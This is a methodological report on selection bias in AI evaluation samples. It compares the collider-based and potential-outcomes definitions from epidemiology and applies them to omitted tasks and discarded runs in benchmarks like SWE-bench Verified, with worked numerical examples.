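# Selection bias in AI evaluation samples: the collider definition and the potential-outcomes definition compared

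## Background: evaluation samples, causal graphs and potential outcomes

An AI evaluation runs a model on a set of tasks and reports how often it succeeds. The score rarely covers all the data it could, because evaluators discard broken tasks, throw away crashed runs, or read only some of the transcripts. If what they drop differs from what they keep, the score can mislead. This problem is usually called selection bias, a term that epidemiologists define in two ways, both drawn from studies of people and disease. One definition concerns associations that appear when an analyst restricts the data according to a common effect of two variables. The other concerns whether potential outcomes, meaning the results that tasks would give under each model, differ between the data kept and the data available. This report seems to be the first published application of the second definition to AI evaluations.

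### Two models, 500 tasks and 23 omissions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each built from a real bug report or request in an open-source Python project. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports scores of 74.9% for GPT-5 and 69.1% for its earlier model o3. Both scores leave out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not reliably pass on OpenAI's infrastructure. The practice is fairly common. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reports scores for its Claude 4 models on all 500 tasks, including 74.5% for the new model.

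GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks, or about 357 successes, while Claude scored 74.5%. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored about 71.5% on the full set; if it had solved them all, it would have scored about 76.1%. Claude's score lies inside that range, so we can't tell from these figures which model is better.

The comparison with o3 is more robust because OpenAI dropped the same tasks for both models. If both had failed all 23, GPT-5's score would fall by more than three points, but its lead over o3 would shrink only from 5.8 points to 5.5. The lead would change a lot only if the two models had performed differently on the missing tasks. It would be 0.9 points if o3 had solved all 23 and GPT-5 none, and 10.1 points in the opposite case.

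A dropped result can distort both a model's absolute score and the capability gap, which is the difference between two models' success rates, though not necessarily equally. Epidemiologists see the same contrast in health surveys. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes UK Biobank, a health study that invited about nine million people and recruited about 5% of them. About 11% of its participants smoked, against 19% of the general population. The sample therefore understates the national smoking rate, but researchers have often assumed that associations between variables in such samples still hold. Munafò and colleagues simulated studies of this kind and found that they may not. In one setting with strong selection, none of 100 simulated studies produced a confidence interval that contained the true association, which was zero. The average error was tiny (a regression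 coefficient of −0.006), but with samples of half a million, the confidence intervals were narrow enough to exclude zero.

### What counts as missing

Most of what follows uses only four variables. X is the model that the evaluator runs (1 for one model, 0 for the other), D is success on the task (1 for success, 0 for failure), S is whether the evaluator keeps the result for scoring (1 if kept), and C is the set of measured task traits, such as difficulty. X usually covers more than the model alone. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that tests of AI agents evaluate a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it search, use tools and recover from errors. Prompts matter too. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt did not help o3.

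The eligible pool is all the tasks, prompts or runs that the evaluation's conclusion is meant to cover. The retained sample is the part of the pool that the evaluator keeps and scores. "Bias" has no meaning until someone names the pool. If OpenAI's conclusion is about the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 23 are missing from the retained sample. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that those 500 were left after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. If the conclusion is about all 1,699, then 1,222 are missing. If it is about programming in general, there is no obvious count of what is missing. Epoch AI calls the benchmark a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding because its issues are clearly written. That is a fair criticism of a claim about real-world coding, but it doesn't apply to a claim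 about the 500 tasks.

A sample can be unrepresentative and still give the right capability gap, if the gap is the same in the tasks left out. Pearce, Beane Freeman and colleagues warn in *Selection bias and other miscellaneous biases* that people often confuse selection bias with a lack of representativeness.

The timing of exclusions affects what curators can select on. Curators reviewed the 1,699 problems before anyone ran the models that the benchmark would later compare, so they could select on task traits but not on how GPT-5 would perform. They removed problems with vague descriptions or with tests that rejected correct answers.

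If an evaluator instead discards runs after they finish, the results can influence the decision. For example, suppose an evaluator discards any run that hits a time limit. A model that works longer on each task will lose more runs, and hard tasks will lose more runs than easy ones, so X and D may both be related to S even though neither is part of the rule.

Selection can also happen later, when people choose which transcripts (logs of what a model did) to read closely. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows the same problem with tasks instead of transcripts. Its reviewers examined the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Treating 59.4% as the flaw rate for all 500 tasks would assume that the tasks o3 consistently solves are flawed just as often.

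### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows which variables affect which. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second in at least some cases. Leaving out the arrow is a stronger claim, because it means there is no effect in any case. A path is a route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, compare paths to pipes through which association flows. Association, unlike causation, can flow against the arrows.

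Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that have the same value of that variable. Analysing only the retained sample therefore means conditioning on S = 1. The effect of conditioning on a variable depends on how the arrows in the causal graph meet at that variable.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. For example, aspirin lowers platelet aggregation (the clumping of blood cells), which reduces heart disease, so aspirin and heart disease are associated. Conditioning on the second variable blocks the chain. If aspirin works only in this way, knowing who takes it does not help predict heart disease among people who all have low platelet aggregation.

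In a fork, two variables share a cause. For example, people who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer because smoking leads to both. The association disappears in a study restricted to nonsmokers because here too, conditioning on the shared cause blocks the path.

A collider is a variable on a path into which two of the path's arrows point. Unlike other variables, it blocks the path until we condition on it. Munafò and colleagues illustrate this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. The coins are independent, so seeing one doesn't help in guessing the other. But if the bell has rung and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Conditioning on the bell has opened the path between the coins. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider, meaning a variable the collider affects, also opens the path. Hernán and Robins give the example of a drug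 that doctors prescribe after diagnosing heart disease. Selecting people who take the drug can create an association between two separate causes of the disease.

A path between two variables carries association unless it contains a noncollider that the analyst has conditioned on, or a collider when the analyst has conditioned on neither it nor any of its descendants. If no path between the two variables carries association, they are independent.

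Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path. In the simplest graph of an evaluation, X → D ← C, the choice of model (X) and the difficulty of the task (C) both affect success (D), so D is a collider on this path. If both models run every task, X and C are independent across all runs. They are dependent among the successful runs, because the weaker model's successes will mostly be on easy tasks. On the path X → D → S, where success affects retention (S), D is the middle of a chain and not a collider.

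### Berkson's hospital

The classic medical case is older than causal graphs. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, discussed the risk of drawing conclusions about two conditions from hospital records alone. According to the online reference work Catalog of Bias, the example was gallbladder disease as a possible cause of diabetes. Either condition can put a person in hospital, so admission is a collider. In an invented population of 10,000 people, suppose each disease affects a tenth of them, independently of the other.

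| | People | Chance of admission | In hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 |

In the whole population, 10% of diabetics and 10% of non-diabetics have gallbladder disease. In the hospital, 75 of 525 diabetics (14%) and 450 of 1,260 non-diabetics (36%) have it. The rates differ because patients without diabetes needed some other reason to be admitted, and gallbladder disease is a common one. A doctor who saw only hospital patients might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

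The result depends on the admission rates. If the hospital admits 90% of people with both diseases, 30% of those with either alone and 10% of those with neither, the wards hold 90, 270, 270 and 810 people, and the share with gallbladder disease is 25% among both the diabetics and the other patients. Admission is still a collider and the doctor still sees only the admitted, but the two diseases are not associated. The direction of the association can also change. *Beyond Berkson*, a 2025 paper, works out when adding a third disease turns the negative correlation positive.

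An open path therefore makes an association possible but does not guarantee it. Inferring an association from an open path requires faithfulness, the further assumption that effects do not cancel out exactly. Hernán and Robins adopt it because exact cancellation is rare in practice, but they list exceptions, including studies that produce the cancellation by design and graphs with deterministic arrows. The second exception is relevant here because evaluators often write deterministic retention rules.

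### Potential outcomes and confounding

The other tool is potential-outcomes notation, which describes what would happen under each treatment. Hernán and Robins introduce it with a patient, Zeus, who dies five days after a heart transplant but would have lived without one. Zeus has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, and the transplant has an effect on him because they differ. An observer sees only the outcome under the treatment Zeus received.

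For an evaluation, write D^x for the result a task would give if model x were run on it. A task with D^1 = 1 and D^0 = 0 is one that the first model would solve and the second would not. The capability gap in the eligible pool is then

P(D^1 = 1) − P(D^0 = 1),

with both probabilities taken over the whole pool. In the same way, S^x records whether the run of model x would be retained. A condition called consistency ties this notation to the data: when the evaluator runs model x, the observed D equals D^x. (A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so D^x is best read as the result of one attempt, with a probability attached.) Causal graphs in their ordinary form show D but not D^x, which is why some authors redraw them as single-world intervention graphs, or SWIGs, to show the potential outcomes under one intervention.

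Confounding arises when treatment and outcome share a cause. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the drug will look worse than it is. Exchangeability rules this out. It means that D^x is independent of X, so if the two groups had swapped treatments, each would have done as well, on average, as the other did. Sometimes exchangeability holds only among cases with the same C. Medical researchers randomise treatment to secure exchangeability.

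Evaluators can usually do better than randomise, because they can run both models on the same task. Truong and Koyejo treat the results of any evaluation as a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. In a crossed design, every model runs every task, so every cell has a result. Their table for SWE-bench is complete, with 134 rows and 500 columns. A crossed design compares models on the same tasks, so nothing about the tasks can confound the comparison. The evaluator also sees both potential outcomes for each task, whereas a doctor would see only one for each patient.

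LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the model-problem pairs have results, because the older models ran on earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. If the later problems are harder, comparing plain averages makes the older models look better than they should. This is confounding, with the date of the problem as the shared cause. Comparing two models only on problems that both have run removes this confounding.

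A crossed design does not protect against selection. The primer *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* notes that in medicine, too, the way people enter a study can distort an estimate even after researchers have dealt carefully with confounding. But evaluators can often repair a crashed task and run it again, while medical researchers usually can't bring back a patient who left a trial years ago. Anthropic did this for SWE-bench Verified, going from 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the full 500 in later releases.

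With complete results, an evaluator can also check how much an omission would have changed a score. Epoch AI took a published score for GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, that covered all 500 tasks, and recalculated it without the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out. The score went from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, where a model solves every other task and none of those 16, the omission would have raised the score by 3.2 points. This check covers only one model and a different list from OpenAI's 23, so it does not prove that OpenAI's omission had little effect on GPT-5's score, but it does make the extreme figures above look unlikely. An evaluator cannot always rerun the missing tasks, because the developer may have withdrawn the model or a task may depend on a website that no longer exists. In those cases, the evaluator can only reason about why the result is missing.

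## Selection bias as conditioning on a common effect

Epidemiologists long had separate names for many selection biases, such as volunteer bias, nonresponse bias, loss to follow-up and badly chosen controls. According to the textbooks, these biases shared a consequence: the association between exposure and disease differs between the people analyzed and the people eligible for analysis. In *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) argued that they also share a causal structure. In each of them, the analyst conditions on a common effect of two variables. One is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome.

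That allows four basic patterns. In the notation used so far, with X for the exposure, D for the outcome, S for staying in the analysis, and U and W for other causes, they are:

- X → S ← D
- X → S ← U → D
- X ← W → S ← D
- X ← W → S ← U → D

Other variables may lie along the arrows, and S may be a descendant of the collider. UC Davis' *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on Hernán and Robins' textbook, illustrates the simplest pattern with folic acid and heart malformations in babies. Folic acid makes a live birth more likely and malformations make it less likely, so a study of only live births conditions on a common effect of the two. Assigning folic acid at random would not remove this problem.

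### How an association appears without an effect

In a case-control study, investigators compare how common an exposure is among people with a disease (cases) and people without it (controls). Hernán and colleagues imagine such a study of estrogens and heart attacks in which the investigators pick too many controls from women with hip fractures. Estrogens protect against hip fractures, so these controls are less likely than other women to take estrogens.

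Suppose that half of all women take estrogens, and that estrogens halve the risk of hip fracture but don't affect the risk of heart attack. Half of the cases will then be taking estrogens. If every control has a hip fracture, only a third of the controls will be taking them. The odds of taking estrogens (the probability of taking them divided by the probability of not taking them) are therefore 1 among the cases and 1/2 among the controls. The odds ratio is 2, so a drug that has no effect on heart attacks appears to double the odds of having one.

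Loss to follow-up causes selection bias less directly. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of whether antiretroviral treatment prevents AIDS in people with HIV, and assume for the sake of argument that it does not. Some treated patients drop out because of side effects. Patients with badly weakened immune systems, who are the most likely to develop AIDS, also tend to drop out, because they are too ill to attend. This is the pattern X → S ← U → D, where U is the state of the immune system. In the invented figures below, 10% of patients with mild immune damage and 40% of those with severe damage develop AIDS, whether or not they are treated.

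| | Started | Stayed | AIDS among those who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, mild | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| Untreated, severe | 500 | 300 | 120 |
| Treated, mild | 500 | 300 | 30 |
| Treated, severe | 500 | 100 | 40 |

Among all patients who started, the risk of AIDS is 25% with or without treatment. Among those who stayed, it is 22% for the untreated (165 of 750) and 17.5% for the treated (70 of 400), so a useless treatment seems to cut the risk by a fifth. Treated patients who stayed despite side effects probably had no second strong reason to leave, so severe cases make up only 25% of them, compared with 40% of the untreated patients who stayed.

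Randomising the treatment would not have prevented the bias, because the patients left afterwards. Randomisation protects against it when selection comes first. If people volunteer before they are randomly assigned, the assignment can't affect who volunteers or share a cause with volunteering, so none of the four patterns can arise.

The investigators can correct the bias if they recorded how ill each patient was. When they compare patients of the same severity, the risk is the same with or without treatment, at 10% for the mildly ill and 40% for the severely ill. They can also use inverse probability weighting, in which each patient who stayed also represents similar patients who left. Only a fifth of the severely ill treated patients stayed, so each of them counts five times, and each mildly ill treated patient counts 1/0.6 times. The weighted treated group then has 250 cases per 1,000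 patients, the correct risk. Hernán and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure of having recorded every factor that affects both staying and the outcome.

### How large the bias becomes

If 200 of the severely ill treated patients had stayed instead of 100, there would have been no bias in the table, even though the path would still have been open. Treatment would have multiplied the chance of staying by two thirds in both severity groups, and the mix of mild and severe cases would have been the same with and without treatment.

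For the simplest pattern, X → S ← D, there is an exact formula. Write s(x, d) for the chance of retention when X = x and D = d. Then

odds ratio in the retained sample = odds ratio in the eligible pool × [s(1,1) × s(0,0)] / [s(1,0) × s(0,1)].

In the hospital example from the background section, the multiplier is 0.3 with the first set of admission rates. With the second set it is exactly 1, which is why the two diseases were not associated among admitted patients.

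Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write the same result as a model for retention:

log P(S = 1 | X, D) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂D + δ₃XD.

Selection multiplies the odds ratio by e^δ₃, where the interaction δ₃ measures how much X changes the proportional effect of D on retention. The separate effects of X and D on retention, δ₁ and δ₂, do not change the odds ratio, however large they are. This result refines an earlier remark by Hernán and colleagues that the size of the bias depends on the strength of the arrows.

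Selection can bias the risk ratio even when it leaves the odds ratio unchanged. Suppose 20% of exposed people and 10% of unexposed people get a disease, and a study keeps everyone who falls ill but only half of those who stay well. The odds ratio is 2.25 before and after selection, but the risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.83. Gkatzionis and colleagues show that, without an interaction, selection does not bias the risk ratio if the outcome does not affect selection or the exposure does not affect the outcome.

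Real retention rules need not follow the log-additive model, so they also ran simulations of ten million people each under three other models. Two were standard S-shaped models (logistic and probit), and the third kept people whose score on a hidden scale was either very low or very high. A small bias remained even when these models contained no interaction, and it grew as the share of people selected fell from 90% to 10%. When the exposure had only two values, fitting the log-additive model still gave an interaction that matched the bias, even though that model was wrong.

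They then looked for the bias in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which recruited pregnant women in the early 1990s. A child's sex is determined at random at conception, so it should be almost unrelated to the mother's education, and in the full cohort the two were not associated. But only 22.0% of sons and 35.9% of daughters took part in a questionnaire at age 20, and participation also depended on the mother's education. Among those who took part, each step up in the mother's education was associated with about 12% higher odds that the child was a boy (p = 0.000016). The estimated bias in the regression coefficient was 0.134, and the estimated interaction was 0.133.

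All six maternal traits in the study predicted participation in the questionnaire, but only education and smoking showed signs of bias. A researcher who checked only which traits predicted participation would have worried about the other four as well. The method is limited because it requires data on people who did not take part, which most studies lack.

### Common effects and common causes

The structural definition separates selection bias from confounding, which comes from a shared cause of exposure and outcome. Confounding exists in the full population, while selection bias appears only when the analyst conditions on the common effect. Hernán notes that economists often call confounding "selection bias".

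The distinction does not always affect the analysis. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a study of physical activity and heart disease among firefighters. People who like physical activity are more likely to be active and to become firefighters. Parental income and status affect who becomes a firefighter and also, through childhood diet, who gets heart disease. These facts create no confounding in the general population, but among firefighters they make activity and heart disease associated even if activity has no effect. Hernán and colleagues concede that the investigators have to adjust for parental status whatever they call the problem. The graph is still useful at the design stage, because the investigators can see from it that they need data on parental status, which a study of the general population would not need.

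In other studies the distinction determines which method works. Suppose doctors treat HIV patients twice, and choose the second treatment based on each patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells. The count depends on the first treatment and on the patient's underlying immune damage, which also affects the final outcome. If the analyst ignores the count, it confounds the effect of the second treatment. But comparing patients with equal counts conditions on a common effect of the first treatment and the immune damage, which biases the estimate for the first treatment. Inverse probability weighting can adjust for the confounding without creating this bias.

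### A distortion without a collider

Selection can also change a result when S is not a collider. Kenah's *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2021) reanalyses the standard example, which comes from Greenland's *Response and follow-up bias in cohort studies* (1977). In that example, loss to follow-up appeared unrelated to exposure, but the risk ratio was 2.05 among the people still under observation and 1.69 in the full cohort. At the usual 5% threshold, the association was statistically significant in the observed group (p = 0.020) but not in the full cohort (p = 0.065).

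Hernán analysed the example in *Selection bias without colliders* (2017), using a graph like this one:

X → D ← C → S

Here C causes the disease, D, and also affects who stays in the study. The only collider is D, and comparing the risks of exposed and unexposed people does not condition on it. No noncausal path opens between the exposure, X, and D, so there is no selection bias under the structural definition.

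The risk ratio can still change. Suppose an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 30% in older people and leaves it at 10% in younger people. In a cohort with equal numbers of each, the risk is 20% with the exposure and 10% without it, a ratio of 2. If half of the younger people in each exposure group drop out, the risk among the remaining exposed people is 23.3% and the ratio is 2.33. If half of the older people drop out instead, the ratio is 1.67. These last two ratios are correct for the people who remain, but not for the full cohort.

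This distortion occurs only if the exposure has an effect and the effect measure varies with C. If the exposure had no effect, exposed and unexposed people would have equal risks in each age group. Since both groups lose the same proportions of old and young people, their overall risks would stay equal.

Kenah points out that Greenland's data are weak evidence for the mechanism. Disease risk did not differ detectably between the people lost to follow-up and the people observed (p = 0.49), so the gap between 2.05 and 1.69 could easily be due to chance. When Kenah multiplied the size of the cohort by 100 and kept all the proportions the same, the difference in risk became significant (p = 0.03), but so did the association between exposure and loss to follow-up (p = 0.00024). That association suggests an arrow from X to S, which would make S a collider. The case for selection bias without colliders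 is therefore supported by sound arithmetic, but not by this cohort.

### Noncollapsibility

The odds ratio can change when groups are combined, even if it is the same in every group. In Kenah's example, the untreated risk is 20% when C = 0 and 80% when C = 1, and treatment doubles the odds in both groups. The last row of this table combines equal numbers from each group.

| | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Untreated odds | Treated odds | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
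|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 20% | 33.3% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| C = 1 | 80% | 88.9% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| Combined | 50% | 61.1% | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.22 |

The combined odds ratio is 1.57, although treatment and C are unrelated and the odds ratio is 2 in both groups. The combined risks are averages of the risks in the two groups, but odds are a nonlinear function of risk, so the combined odds ratio need not be an average of the two groups' odds ratios. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. If everyone with C = 1 left the study, the odds ratio would rise from 1.57 to 2.00, even though there is no collider and the treatment's effect on each person is unchanged.

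Risk differences and risk ratios are collapsible: if they are the same in every group and there is no confounding, the combined figure is the same too. The capability gap is a risk difference, so noncollapsibility can't distort it, but effect modification can. In the table, treatment adds 13.3 percentage points when C = 0 and 8.9 when C = 1, so the overall difference depends on the mix of the two groups. An effect that is constant on one scale, such as the odds ratio, almost always varies on others, such as the risk difference.

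### Does selection bias require selection?

An analyst who includes a collider in a regression conditions on it without dropping anyone. Hernán and colleagues count the resulting bias as selection bias because, as in the CD4 example, comparing patients with equal counts means looking at one subset at a time. Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich (2023) disagree in *Selection bias requires selection*. They distinguish collider restriction bias, which comes from keeping only one level of the collider, from collider adjustment bias, which comes from putting the collider in a regression. They would call the latter overadjustment, since nobody has selected a sample.

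Early studies of Covid-19 are an example of the restriction version. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains that these studies used data on people who had been tested. Many of them were either severely ill or health workers, who were tested often because of their jobs. Among those tested, health workers were less likely to be severely ill, so working in health care looked protective.

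Other authors draw the boundaries differently. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016) uses "collider bias" for both restriction and adjustment, while *When selection becomes selection bias* (Laugesen, Dekkers and colleagues, 2025) treats collider-conditioning bias as one type of selection bias among several. The mathematics of the open path is the same either way, but Lu, Gonsalves and Westreich have a practical point because the remedies differ. Someone who has adjusted for a collider still has all the data and can rerun the analysis without the adjustment, whereas someone with only the retained sample has to recover the missing results or make assumptions about them.

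### The case for a narrow definition

Hernán now describes conditioning on a collider as the structure of selection bias "under the null", meaning when the exposure has no effect, and treats the other cases separately. This separation makes sense because, without confounding, any association that selection produces under the null is entirely spurious. In the HIV example, the treatment didn't work for any group of patients. But in the example of older and younger people, the exposure did cause disease, and the ratio of 2.33 was correct for the people who remained. The first kind of error is worse for someone who wants to know whether a chemical causes cancer at all.

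The narrow definition also does not depend on the choice of effect measure. If exposure and outcome are independent, the risk difference is 0 and the risk ratio and odds ratio are 1; otherwise, all three differ from those values. Away from the null, selection can change one measure without changing another, so whether selection counts as bias may depend on which measure the researcher reports. An investigator can also look for an open collider path before collecting data, whereas checking for effect modification requires some knowledge of how the effect varies.

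These advantages matter most when the question is whether there is an effect. An evaluator comparing two AI models usually expects some gap and wants to know how large it is. Dropping tasks on which the gap is unusually wide or narrow will give the wrong answer for the eligible pool, even if the graph has no collider at S.

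## Selection bias defined by potential outcomes

Kenah's definition of selection bias covers distortions that arise without a collider as well as those that colliders cause. Kenah posted it as a preprint in 2020, and *Epidemiology* published it in 2023. The definition concerns how retention relates to potential outcomes, so the analyst first redraws the causal graph as a single-world intervention graph (SWIG).

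### Splitting the node for the model

Suppose two models run every task in the pool. The choice of model (X) and the difficulty of the task (C) both affect success (D). Hard tasks also crash the test machine more often, and one model's provider drops more connections, so C and X both affect retention (S). The graph has four arrows: X → D, X → S, C → D and C → S.

Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs* (2013), explain how to turn such a graph into a SWIG. The analyst imagines setting X to some value x, and splits the node for X into two halves with no arrow between them. One half, still labelled X, represents the model the evaluator actually ran and keeps any arrows into X. The other half, labelled x, represents the model the imagined intervention imposes and takes over the arrows out of X. Richardson and Robins's *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations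 for Statistical Causality* (2023) calls these the random half and the fixed half.

The analyst then relabels everything downstream of x as a potential outcome. D becomes D^x, the result if model x ran the task, and S becomes S^x. C keeps its name because the choice of model doesn't change how hard a task is. The new graph has the arrows x → D^x, x → S^x, C → D^x and C → S^x, and no arrows enter or leave X.

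The usual rules about paths still apply, except that the fixed half blocks every path through it, because a constant can't carry association. The path D^x ← x → S^x is therefore closed, and the only open path between success and retention is D^x ← C → S^x. Conditioning on difficulty closes that one too. Nothing connects X to D^x, so exchangeability holds, as expected when both models run every task.

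Each SWIG shows one intervention. Setting x to 1 gives a graph with D^1, setting it to 0 gives a graph with D^0, and no graph contains both. Richardson and Robins designed SWIGs this way because even a randomised experiment doesn't show how the same patient would fare under both treatments. Kenah's conditions never require D^1 and D^0 on the same graph.

An older graphical test for confounding deletes the arrows out of X and checks whether X and D are still connected. Richardson and Robins accept that this test gives correct answers, but its graph represents a world in which X has no effect, whereas a SWIG still includes that effect.

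### The two conditions

Write ⊥ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given". Kenah assumes that D does not affect X, and starts from exchangeability. The analyst needs a set C of measured variables, none of them affected by X, such that D^x ⊥ X | C. There is then no unmeasured selection bias if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Cohort condition: S^x ⊥ D^x | (X, C)
- Case-control condition: S^d ⊥ X | (D, C)

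For an evaluation, the cohort condition means that the chance that the evaluator keeps model x's run does not depend on whether model x would solve the task, among tasks with the same measured traits. The case-control condition means that the evaluator is equally likely to keep either model's run, among runs with the same result on tasks with the same measured traits.

S^d indicates whether the evaluator would keep a run if someone set its result to d, for example by changing a pass to a fail while leaving everything else unchanged. To check the case-control condition, the analyst draws another SWIG, splitting D instead of X.

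Neither condition implies the other. In the example with crashes and dropped connections, the cohort condition holds given difficulty, but the case-control condition fails because the evaluator loses more of one model's runs. If reviewers instead read every failed transcript and a random tenth of the successful ones, the cohort condition fails because success affects retention. The case-control condition holds because, for a given outcome, the reviewers keep both models' transcripts at the same rate.

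X must not affect the variables in C, because conditioning on them could then remove part of the effect being measured. Suppose an evaluator discards runs that hit a time limit, then tries to correct the selection bias by comparing runs of equal length. Among one model's runs of a given length, retention is independent of success, since retention depends only on length. But the model partly determines the length, so comparing runs of equal length removes any advantage that a model gains by working longer and does not give the capability gap.

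Kenah defines descriptive selection bias separately, for studies that seek only the association rather than the causal effect. It is present when both S ⊥ D | (X, C) and S ⊥ X | (D, C) fail, where C may include variables that X affects, such as run length. Kenah proves that a sample free of selection bias for the causal effect is also free of descriptive selection bias, but a sample free of descriptive selection bias can still have selection bias for the causal effect.

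Unlike the version above, the published case-control condition also lets the analyst condition on other variables that D does not affect, even if X affects them, provided that under each model they are unrelated to the potential outcome given C. For example, reviewers might prefer transcripts that include the model's reasoning, which one provider supplies more often than the other. The analyst could adjust for whether the reasoning is included, as long as its presence is unrelated to success among the same model's runs on similar tasks.

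### What the cohort condition recovers

Under the cohort condition, the retained sample gives the right success rate for each kind of task. The derivation takes three steps:

P(D^x = 1 | C = c)
= P(D^x = 1 | X = x, C = c), by exchangeability
= P(D^x = 1 | X = x, C = c, S^x = 1), by the cohort condition
= P(D = 1 | X = x, C = c, S = 1), by consistency.

The last line contains only things that the evaluator can observe. Averaging it over the mix of tasks in the pool gives the model's overall success rate:

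P(D^x = 1) = Σ_c P(D = 1 | X = x, C = c, S = 1) × P(C = c).

An evaluator who has both models' success rates can calculate any comparison of them, including the capability gap, the ratio and the odds ratio.

| | Tasks | Stronger model solves | Weaker model solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 300 | 270 (90%) | 180 (60%) |
| Hard | 200 | 80 (40%) | 60 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 350 (70%) | 240 (48%) |

The capability gap is 22 points. If the test machine crashes on a random half of the hard tasks, the scores on the remaining 400 tasks are 77.5% and 52.5%, a gap of 25 points. But the success rates on easy tasks and on hard tasks are unchanged, apart from chance, so weighting them by the pool's mix of 60% easy and 40% hard recovers the original scores of 70% and 48%, and the gap of 22 points.

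By Kenah's definition, this sample has no unmeasured selection bias given difficulty, yet the raw gap of 25 points is wrong. When a sample has no such bias, adjusting for the measured traits is enough, but the evaluator still has to make the adjustment. The evaluator also needs to know how difficult the dropped tasks were, or at least the mix of difficulty in the whole pool.

The derivation also requires that tasks of every difficulty have some chance of entering the sample, which the two conditions do not include. If the machine had crashed on every hard task, S would be 0 for all of them. The cohort condition would still hold given difficulty, because a constant is independent of everything, but no hard tasks would be left for estimating a success rate. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list this requirement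 separately as positivity of trial participation, which means that every combination of relevant traits in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the trial.

They also warn that researchers can't test whether participants and non-participants with the same traits would have had the same average outcomes, because researchers don't see the non-participants' outcomes under the trial's treatments. Evaluators can test the equivalent assumption about tasks if they rerun some of the dropped ones.

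### What the case-control condition recovers

If only the case-control condition holds, the success rates in the retained sample can be badly wrong. Suppose reviewers keep all the failures in the invented pool and a tenth of the successes. That leaves 35 successes and 150 failures from the stronger model, and 24 successes and 260 failures from the weaker one. The apparent success rates are 19% and 8%, and the gap is about 10 points instead of 22.

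The odds ratio survives. It is (350 × 260) / (150 × 240) = 2.53 in the pool and (35 × 260) / (150 × 24) = 2.53 in the retained sample. To see why, use Bayes' rule to rewrite the odds that model x succeeds on tasks with traits c:

P(D = 1 | X = x, C = c) / P(D = 0 | X = x, C = c)
= [P(X = x | D = 1, C = c) / P(X = x | D = 0, C = c)] × [P(D = 1 | C = c) / P(D = 0 | C = c)].

The last bracket is the same for both models, so it cancels when we divide one model's odds by the other's. The resulting odds ratio depends only on how the successes are split between the two models and how the failures are split. Under the case-control condition, selection does not change either split. The odds ratio is then causal if exchangeability holds.

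Unlike the odds ratio, the difference and the ratio of success rates can change when a sample is selected by outcome. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, point out that odds ratios, and functions of them, are the only measures of association that don't depend on how common each outcome is overall, which reviewers change when they keep a tenth of the successes.

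Kenah notes that recovering the risks themselves requires outside information about the eligible population. An evaluator who still has the pass or fail result of every run can count them. Even without those records, if both models ran every task, each started with the same number of runs. The retained successes, 35 to 24, must then be in the same ratio as the models' success rates, and the retained failures, 150 to 260, must be in the same ratio as their failure rates. Only success rates of 70% and 48% fit both ratios, so the evaluator can recover them without knowing what share of the successes the reviewers kept. This method fails when the models are about equally good, because both ratios are then close to 1 and almost any success rate fits.

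*Graphical tools for detection and control of selection bias with multiple exposures* (Schnell and Kenah, 2024) describes a medical version. A case-control study shows how common an exposure is among people with the disease, and a separate representative sample shows how common it is in the population. Together they give the risk ratio, which can't be calculated from the case-control study alone.

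A further limitation of the case-control condition is that it doesn't identify the effect within the retained sample. In the example, the odds ratio of 2.53 describes the 500 tasks, not the ones whose transcripts the reviewers kept. Schnell and Kenah explain the difference by imagining the exposure as two parts, one that affects the outcome and one that affects only selection. Under the cohort condition, the part that affects the outcome has no effect on selection. Dropped connections fit this description, since the same model on better servers would solve the same tasks and lose fewer runs. A time limit may not fit it, because if a model solves more tasks by checking its work, and the checking makes its runs longer, then the same checking that helps it succeed also gets its runs discarded, and the two parts can't be separated.

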